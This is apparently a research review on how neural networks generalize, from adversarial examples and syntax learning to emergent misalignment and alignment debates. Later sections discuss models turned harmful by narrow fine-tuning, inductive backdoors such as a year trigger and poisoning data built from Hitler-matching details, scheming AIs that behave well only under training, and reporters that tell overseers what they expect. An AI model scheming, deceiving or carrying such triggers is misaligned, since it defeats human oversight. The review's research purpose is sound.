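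In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. To explain the relabelling experiment, they propose that the alterations encode combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, so a new network can learn something real from them, but they did not test this.

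*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. In an artificial task with strongly correlated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network worked on another. With uncorrelated inputs, 5% did. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

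Image classifiers gave a less clear result. For each attack, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict how much it would push the network towards each class not involved in it. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, though attacks can still fool such networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and that it complements the account based on non-robust features.

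In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts. In an artificial dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, so it had fewer features to fit in. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, which an attack could easily overwhelm.

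By 2026, the dispute was mainly about how much each explanation contributes. Stevinson and colleagues write that no single cause is generally accepted, and Crawford and colleagues' measurements support at least two. Later work has not overturned the finding that networks can learn to classify real photographs from patterns that people don't see. Crawford and colleagues reproduced it, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

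### How much people pick up

People may partly perceive these patterns. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Many of those images looked odd, and some resembled television static, so people could reason about how a machine might label them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options.

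*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used subtler changes to natural photographs. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. The researchers had used neural networks to guide the changes, altering one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked which copy looked more like a cat, even if both plainly showed an omelette. In other blocks of trials they asked about the truck instead, so people couldn't do well just by picking the more distorted copy.

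With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. In a separate test where people named what was in the picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

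Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. If so, they differ partly in how much weight they give these regularities, since a signal that only slightly shifts a person's forced choice can decide a network's answer. The network's rule is still not what people intend, because someone who labels an image as an omelette doesn't want a faint trace of cat to outweigh the omelette. It's also unclear how much of the effect on people comes from the patterns that matter most to networks. People responded more to alterations that followed the edges of objects, which may just be the part of the signal that human eyes can use.

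### Real properties or artefacts

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should count as features. They built one training set containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. For those three, they then added a simple classifier. They scored each set by the accuracy of networks trained on it relative to networks trained on the original images, and took the lowest score across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

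This is a stricter standard than predicting the label, because a pattern could be a good sign of frogs and still be of little use for filling in missing patches. The result does show that a network's use of these patterns depends on what developers train it to do, and not only on the photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) distinguishes predictive patterns that are real features, available only to "alien" perception, from those that are artefacts of deep learning, which he compares to lens flares. A lens flare is a good sign that there was a bright light nearby, but it comes from the camera, not the scene. Scientists usually try to remove such artefacts from their data even when they help with prediction. Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue", because past predictive success doesn't settle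 which properties to keep relying on. He argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether these patterns are real properties of what was photographed or artifacts such as lens flare. They predict the classes of unmodified photographs, and networks with different architectures find similar ones, as one would expect of real properties. But many depend on the training method, and some stop being predictive when an image is slightly blurred, which is more typical of artifacts.

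A doctor might welcome a network that detects a real sign of disease in a tissue slide, even if no human eye could see it, but reject the same network on learning that the pattern it detected came from the scanner. The people who build a training set may have no settled view on whether a network should use patterns they have never noticed. Mouton and colleagues say it's unclear whether doctors would prefer the more accurate network or the one that is easier to interpret and handles damaged images better, and they suggest asking doctors.

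## How language models and other sequence models extend their training

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so what is simple for them might be closer to what is simple for people. Experiments on language models and other sequence models have found that the two match in some cases but not in others.

### Which verb to move

English speakers turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, they move the one from the main clause, which isn't always the first one.

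| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions like the one about newts, where the two rules agree, and tested them on questions like the one about zebras. Their introductory example is very close to the toy case. A learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick" could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue object".

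The networks had to either repeat a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a symbol at the end. In training, sentences like the one about zebras appeared only among the statements to repeat, so the networks never saw one turned into a question. McCoy and colleagues then tested which auxiliary the networks put first when turning such sentences into questions.

Linguists have argued about this case for decades. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but all learn the main-clause rule anyway, and concluded that people have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure. Others think a preference for simplicity could explain why children learn this rule.

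Most of the recurrent networks that McCoy and colleagues tested moved the first auxiliary. LSTMs, a common type, typically chose the main clause's auxiliary in at most 5% of cases. GRUs, a closely related type, chose it in 1%, 17% or 78% of cases, depending on how the network looked back at earlier words. For another type, the rate ranged from 17% to 90% when only the random seed changed.

Part of the gap between LSTMs and GRUs arose because GRUs keep their internal numbers between −1 and 1, which probably makes it harder to count words and so to track which auxiliary came first. Adding a similar limit to an LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%. Only networks that received the correct phrase structure of every sentence followed the structural rule both in this task and in a second one about verb endings.

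### Why predicting whole sentences helps

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks and found that transformers did better when trained as language models. A language model learns to predict every word of its training text, which here includes both the statement and the question. The other objectives only required the network to produce the question or choose a few words in it.

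Only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule. On English questions, the language models followed it 76% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. The best average for any other training objective was 60%, even though Ahuja and colleagues tried networks of many sizes.

A language model has to account for whole sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that a grammar in which phrases contain other phrases can do this more simply than one that works from word to word. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the grammar with nested phrases, even though its rule for forming questions is longer than "move the first auxiliary".

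They tested the idea on an easier task, choosing between "my zebra by the yaks swims" and "my zebra by the yaks swim". Under the structural rule the verb agrees with the subject, and under the linear rule with the nearest noun. They wrote a grammar for each rule and gave it two scores. The first is the logarithm of the grammar's prior probability, which is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The second is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the training sentences. Their sum expresses the same trade-off as the compression account, with the signs reversed. They also scored a grammar that lists every sentence type and one that lets any type of word follow any other.

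| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit | Total | Simplicity, 12 sentence types | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the structural grammar has the best combined score for simplicity and fit. The linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the structural one. Transformers trained on these sentences made the verb agree with the subject almost every time. With 12 sentence types, the any-order grammar has the best score, and transformers made the verb agree with the subject only about half the time, following neither the structural nor the linear rule consistently.

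This gives some support to the idea that networks choose the simplest account of their data, but the evidence comes from only two training sets and a few handwritten grammars. The prediction also depends on which grammars are compared. On the smaller set, the structural grammar still scores better than the linear one, so scoring only those two would have led to the wrong prediction that the transformers would follow the subject. Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and don't claim that the networks contain these grammars.

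A network can also learn both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained language model that followed the structural rule on 30% of the test questions, and switched off different parts of it. Switching off one set of parts left a network that always followed the structural rule, and switching off another left one that never did. Both rules remained in the network for the rest of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule.

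### Help from a different task

Ahuja and colleagues' networks had been trained to repeat sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about zebras. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how much this training mattered. They kept the same ambiguous questions, varied only the statements to be repeated, and trained 50 networks on each version. All 50 networks failed to learn the structural rule when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, but the networks strongly favoured the rule when all of the statements had one.

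Repeating a statement gives no direct evidence about which auxiliary to move to form a question. But when a clause separates the subject from its verb, a language model has to track the sentence's structure to predict the verb. The networks learned to do this for repeating statements and then used it for forming questions. In the toy case, this would be like adding pictures that make shape useful for some other purpose, without ever labelling a blue triangle.

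Mixed statements gave unpredictable results. Some networks ended up always using the structural rule, some never used it, and others kept switching during training, although all answered ordinary test questions perfectly. Networks memorized how to handle each sentence structure when the statements contained fewer than five, and reliably settled on a general rule when they contained at least 50. When only 1% of the statements had a clause in the middle, but those few were varied enough, networks reliably learned the wrong general rule, which was to move the first auxiliary.

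Here the networks learned the rule people intend, without needing examples that separate the two rules. This also suggests why large language models might do the same, since they learn to predict whole sentences from very varied text. But these transformers were tiny, with a vocabulary of 72 words, and the result depended on both the training objective and the data. The rule they learned is also the one people follow when they speak, which may not be the one people would find easiest to state.

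### Ellipses and forces

Transformers' trouble with parity is one mismatch outside vision. A different kind appeared in the study of planetary orbits mentioned earlier, where a network did its training task very well without learning the law the researchers had in mind.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted their next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a sun and a planet is

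*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

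The team found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned such a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The original task only required the network to know which moves were legal, so it could do well without tracking the board exactly.

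Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. One problem was that the original network received positions as 7,000 separate symbols for each axis, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to them during training. Their transformer then predicted simplified orbits well, but it still didn't represent forces precisely unless they limited how much of the earlier trajectory it could use.

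| Positions the network could use | Ellipse, *R*² | Force, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

These numbers measure how accurately Liu and colleagues could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect. With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With two positions, it seems to have calculated a force. Reading a quantity from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, but the reversal is hard to explain if it doesn't.

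The network that could use 100 positions also made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's description was therefore a sensible choice for the training task, and a person had chosen it too. Physicists value Newton's law partly because it applies to much more than orbits, but the training data covered only orbits. So the result is weak evidence that what is simple for a network differs from what is simple for a person. It is better evidence that a network can learn a good rule for its training task that doesn't carry over to the tasks people hoped it would help with.

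Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other times were mostly poor. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

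### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Language models can also learn shortcuts from the form of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies *syntactic templates*, which are common sequences of parts of speech. If questions about countries usually follow one template, a model may associate that template with countries. In the paper's main example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

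Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on about 21,600 facts, using a different template for each type of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre. The table shows how often the largest model, which has 13 billion weights, answered correctly.

| Wording | Template used in training | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
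| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Rephrased with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by about half when a fact appeared in another subject's template, but replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same. This suggests that the model relied heavily on form. But the model did not cope with the random words, which it should have handled if it used only the parts of speech, so it must have used something else as well.

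The training sentences may have encouraged the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept them vague, with phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so the words gave very little indication of which type of fact to give, while the template indicated it reliably. A person learning from these sentences might have relied on their form too.

More natural data gave similar results, but they are harder to interpret. When classifying messages as positive or negative, a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model scored 85% on reworded versions of its familiar templates and 48% on reworded versions of the others. GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 36%, though it may never have trained on this dataset. Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar for a given message if the model had already answered correctly with it. This method sorts the easier combinations of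 template and message into the familiar group, so even a model that didn't use templates would show some drop.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can tie what a model learns too closely to the form of the training examples, but it can also make a model apply a narrow lesson too broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that language models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

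Later studies reproduced the effect with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful material about medicine, finance or sports. On questions outside the training subject, 26.8% of the medical model's answers were misaligned, as were 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, on risky financial data raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%. Most answers were still acceptable in all four cases, so "give harmful answers to everything" is at best a rough description of what these models learned.

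If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the examples fit both "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice about everything". These rules differ on a question about cars, just as the rules in the toy case differ on the blue triangle. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why models tend towards the broad rule.

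The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* shows that models can learn to give bad medical advice while still answering general questions normally. The training included a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. This penalty serves the same purpose as labelled blue triangles, because it specifies what the model should do outside medicine.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions and found the broad one more efficient and more stable. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model gives a low training error, and stable if the error stays low when the researchers disturb that change. Stability resembles degeneracy, one of the measures of simplicity described earlier. They also found that the broad solution has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining, which fits the idea that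 pretraining makes some rules easier to learn than others.

The broad solution also has a lower training error, which is more puzzling, since both rules call for the same answers to medical questions. A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggested that the narrow solution needs a kind of switch that detects medical questions, and that this switch will sometimes fail. For illustration, if it fails on 1% of the training questions and each failure adds 20 bits of error, the narrow solution's error is on average 0.2 bits per example higher than that of the broad solution, which has no such switch.

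If this is right, the network learns the broad rule partly because it prefers simplicity and partly because the rule fits the training data slightly better in practice. Even a learner without that preference might therefore learn the broad rule. But the rule fits better only because a reliable switch is hard for the network to learn, so the better fit still reflects what is simple for the network.

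In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They tried 29 schedules for how fast the model learns during fine-tuning, using one model and one subject. None produced a model that fit the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. What the model had already learned therefore seems to influence where the harmful behaviour spreads.

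### How robust the effect is

The size of the effect depends on details that have little to do with harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found that it was very sensitive to the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer questions in the standard test also substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

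Models can also learn a harmful habit as a narrow rule tied to some pattern in the training examples, rather than as a broad one. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined seven experimental set-ups and found that models often learn traits that depend on such patterns. A low rate of misalignment in a test therefore doesn't always mean that a model learned nothing harmful, because the test may lack the pattern that triggers the bad behaviour.

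Some critics also question whether "broad" is the right word. Moving from bad medical advice to bad financial advice is a smaller step than moving from insecure code to hostility towards people, and they argue that the evidence for large steps is weaker. Soligo replied that this is mainly a question of definitions, and that the team counts subjects as different if their content is different.

These criticisms concern how common and far-reaching the effect is, but they don't overturn the basic result that models fine-tuned on one harmful subject often give harmful answers about others, even though nothing in the training examples requires it.

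### When people might infer the same rule

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, and Soligo has written that misalignment generalizes "at a higher level than we as humans would expect". This surprise does not necessarily prove that language models have a strange sense of what is simple.

But the experts were predicting what a model would do, which may differ from what they would infer from the examples themselves. Someone who read a hundred harmful answers from the same medical adviser might well conclude that the adviser was malicious and expect harmful advice about money too. They might instead conclude that the adviser was incompetent, and expect bad investment tips but no hostility. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to show people the training examples and ask how the same writer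 would answer an unrelated question.

Other experiments show this more clearly. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds, for example describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This is quite reasonable as a guess about who wrote the bird names, though odd as the behaviour of a computer program. A person living in the 19th century would use those names and would also be impressed by the telegraph.

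In another experiment, Betley and colleagues used the *Terminator* films, whose title character is a villain in the first film and a hero in the sequels. They trained a model to behave well in the settings of the sequels. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it behaved badly, although it had not been trained on any bad behaviour. People who know the films could make the same connection. The team also built a set of 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each detail is harmless and not enough to identify him, but together they point to him, according to the study's abstract, quoted by Schneier on Security. Such data could therefore be used to corrupt a model.

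In these cases, the model seems to have learned the simplest explanation of *who would write this*, and people may find the same explanation simple. This is plausible because a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of writer in pretraining can fit the new examples by changing which writer it imitates. It would have to add an exception to its usual behaviour to change only the bird names. A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* similarly suggests that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule that applies only under certain conditions.

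As with the shape game and the paint samples, whether the result is a failure depends on what the builders wanted. A model that describes the telegraph as new would suit a company making a Victorian game character, but not a museum that wanted a guide to historical bird names. The museum's intended rule, to use old names for birds and otherwise behave normally, is more complicated than acting Victorian on every subject. So the hopeful argument can fail here even if networks and people agree about which rule is simplest.

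The same tendency could sometimes be useful. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans, who worked on both of Betley's studies, discusses whether training a model to behave well in a narrow area could make it behave better in general. The museum could prevent the problem by adding ordinary modern conversations to its training set, but only if it anticipated the problem. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes the same limitation for *inoculation prompting*, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit. Developers have to know which behaviour to ask for, and the researchers expect that to be difficult in practice.

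## What a mismatch in simplicity would mean for an AI's goals and honesty

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that the behaviour people intend is the simplest one that fits the training data. This was false in the museum case, where the intended rule was more complicated than acting Victorian on every subject. For an AI that plans and acts on its own, the premise also covers the system's goals and whether its reports are true. Nobody has measured how simple such goals are for a network, so both sides rely mostly on argument, and some steps in their arguments have much better support than others.

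### Counting possible goals

Some alignment researchers worry about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because this will help it pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting it. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well until training ends, while fewer goals are close to the intended one. Training therefore seems likely to produce a schemer unless something favours the alternatives.

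Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* considers a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, yet trained networks learn to add. Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. The essay cites an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and others rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples.

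Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. That assumption produced the tied vote on the blue triangle, and it doesn't hold in real training. Hubinger replies that the argument should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. There are a huge number of ways to pad a short program for a straight line with useless instructions, so this kind of count favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But nobody knows how to count the weight settings that lead to each possible goal, so nobody can put numbers into the repaired argument.

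In a reply under the essay, Carlsmith defends a weaker version of the argument with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess, even after we learn that Bob once played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. To guess better, we'd have to know what Bob likes. Networks generalize well, which is a clue to what training favours. The leading candidate is simplicity, so the question becomes whether simplicity also favours the intended goal.

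The rule that is simplest for a neural network may not be the one people intend it to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to go right instead. A preference for simplicity can explain why it didn't learn one of the countless stranger rules that would have earned the same reward, but going right was still not the intended goal.

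### A bias that people and networks share

Hubinger accepts that people and networks share much of their inductive bias. Both often generalize well from real-world data, which Hubinger thinks requires a preference for simplicity. But the shared part is only what any successful learner needs. Hubinger argues that even if people and networks shared 99% of their biases, this would not produce alignment.

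Carlsmith gives a reason that success at prediction might not carry over to goals. A preference for simple explanations helps a learner because many patterns in the world are simple. Unless some form of moral realism is true, no similar fact makes one goal correct, so a learner can't get closer to the truth by choosing a simple goal. This seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from a network's good performance on ordinary tasks.

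The pessimistic argument from simplicity goes further, and holds that the preference actively favours scheming:

1. Training favours models that implement simple algorithms.
2. A model's goal is a separate part of it, so two models can differ in their goals alone.
3. Many long-term goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training.
4. The simplest of those goals is simpler than the intended one.

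The experiments with small networks give the first premise some support, though they concern whole functions. Carlsmith's preferred reason for accepting the premise is that a simpler algorithm leaves more of the network's weights free for other uses.

Belrose and Pope reject the second premise. They argue that a system able to pursue any goal placed in it would have to keep a lot of information that its actual task doesn't require, and that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They regard a goal as a summary of how a system behaves, not as something stored inside it. Carlsmith replies that people do seem to have goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He argues that if AI systems come to plan in this way, their goals will explain their behaviour too.

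The third premise applies only to a model that knows it is in training and plans far ahead. The coin-collecting agent learned an unintended rule, but it did neither of these things, so it was not scheming.

Even if all four premises hold, scheming might be complicated in other ways. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that a scheming model needn't store a description of what people want it to do, because it can work this out from its knowledge of the world whenever it acts. This would take extra computing time rather than a longer description. Carlsmith suspects the extra reasoning could need its own weights.

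Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it was no longer in training. Whether this counts against scheming depends on the measure of simplicity. The sharp change makes the schemer's behaviour complex by the measures based on sensitivity and frequency. But its goal stays the same throughout, so a short program could still specify the goal and derive the behaviour from it.

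### How much simpler another goal could be

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can yet compare goals in bits. Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by the length of a program that does the same thing, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights the network itself uses, but nobody knows how to do this for a goal.

Carlsmith still tries to estimate an upper limit on the difference. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes up at most about a million weights on average. A goal that didn't need the concept of honesty would therefore free up at most about a millionth of the model's weights.

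Even that is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to appear honest. The relevant quantity is the number of weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal, which Hubinger describes as adding a "pointer" to the concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a 50-digit binary number can pick out any of them. Assuming one weight per bit and a pointer of average length for the intended goal, the simplest rival could use at most 50 fewer weights, or one part in 20 billion.

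Whether 50 weights is a small difference depends on why training favours simple goals. If it favours them because they leave more of the network free for other tasks, the difference is negligible. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, as in the prior described earlier, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely, however large the model is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models in this proportion. The evidence that it does, even roughly, comes from small networks and simple tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

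Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this implausible and expects any unintended goal to be more closely related to the training tasks. But if being prominent in training makes a goal easier to acquire, that favors the intended goal too.

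### Simple solutions that almost fit

The argument about scheming concerns goals that do equally well in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a problem that can arise even when the intended behaviour does best. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together allow only one way to behave. A rule that follows most of these pages but ignores many exceptions would fit slightly worse but could be much simpler.

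They use singular learning theory to work out when a learner would choose it. For a Bayesian learner with *n* training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

*nℓ* + *λ* log *n*

where *ℓ* is its average error and *λ* is its learning coefficient, the measure of degeneracy described earlier. The learner prefers the solution with the lower cost. It therefore chooses the simple rule for as long as

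*n* / log *n* < Δ*λ* / Δ*ℓ*

where Δ*λ* is how much lower the simple rule's coefficient is and Δ*ℓ* is how much higher its error is. If Δ*λ* is 100 and Δ*ℓ* is 0.01, the learner switches to the intended behaviour after about 117,000 examples. If Δ*ℓ* is 0.001, it needs about 1.4 million.

As in the compression account, enough data favours the better fit. But the average error can fail to reflect what people care about most. An exception that comes up once in a million examples has almost no effect on it, even if ignoring that exception would be disastrous.

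The formula is a result about Bayesian learners, and the idea that it also applies to gradient descent is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. But the simple solution generalized, while the complex one memorized the training tasks. The same mechanism can evidently help or hurt, depending on which solution people want.

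### A better prior inside the network

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes another pessimistic argument. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he blames some of the unwanted ways networks generalize on their universal prior, which poorly matches what people believe. A universal prior gives some weight to every pattern a computer could produce. Any two such priors eventually agree with enough data, but they can disagree a lot before then.

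People bring a great deal of reasoning to a new problem, for example about causes, that a network's initial preferences leave out. A network might therefore predict best by first learning a better way to reason and then applying it. Christiano compares this to programming in a clumsy language where every character has to appear ten times, so a program of 2,000 characters takes 20,000. If an interpreter for a normal language takes 5,000 characters, writing the interpreter first and then the 2,000-character program is shorter, at 7,000 in total.

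Christiano expects the simplest good reasoner of this kind to be goal-directed, meaning that it tries to make good predictions. Many goals could lead it to try to predict well while people are checking its answers. The simplest of these goals might be one that people would never choose, and it might lead to very different behaviour once nobody can check.

A network's prior plausibly differs from people's, and the experiments in which people and networks learned different cues support this. The further claim that a goal-directed reasoner could arise inside the network is far more speculative. Belrose and Pope trace much of the literature on scheming to Christiano's earlier work on Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that no computer can carry out. They think neural networks are nothing like it. Christiano says it's unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

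As a remedy, Christiano proposes replacing the network's prior with people's own. People would judge how plausible a written account of the world is, and what it implies about each example. The best account would have the highest total score for plausibility and fit with the examples. This resembles the scoring of grammars in the last section, with human judgement in place of a count of symbols.

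### Reporting the truth or predicting a belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies similar concerns to honesty. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show under each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it.

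People therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter get all of these right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports what happened. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person. If people mislabel even a few of the training cases, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

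Whether simplicity favours honesty depends on the predictor. The human simulator needs a complete model of how a person understands the world, but the size of that model depends only on people. The direct translator needs only a rule for each concept in its answers, but those rules can get longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like human thinking. A short rule can find the number of people in a room if the predictor represents solid objects, but the rule could be very long if it represents atoms or fields. Beyond some point, it is simpler to predict what a person would say than to translate.

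Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favor the translator over the human simulator. The most promising is to penalize computing time, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator must also reproduce the human's reasoning. This could still fail if the human reasoning needed for the training questions isn't very hard. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rejects another idea, that of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could use the predictor's internal activity as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video, giving varied answers without being honest.

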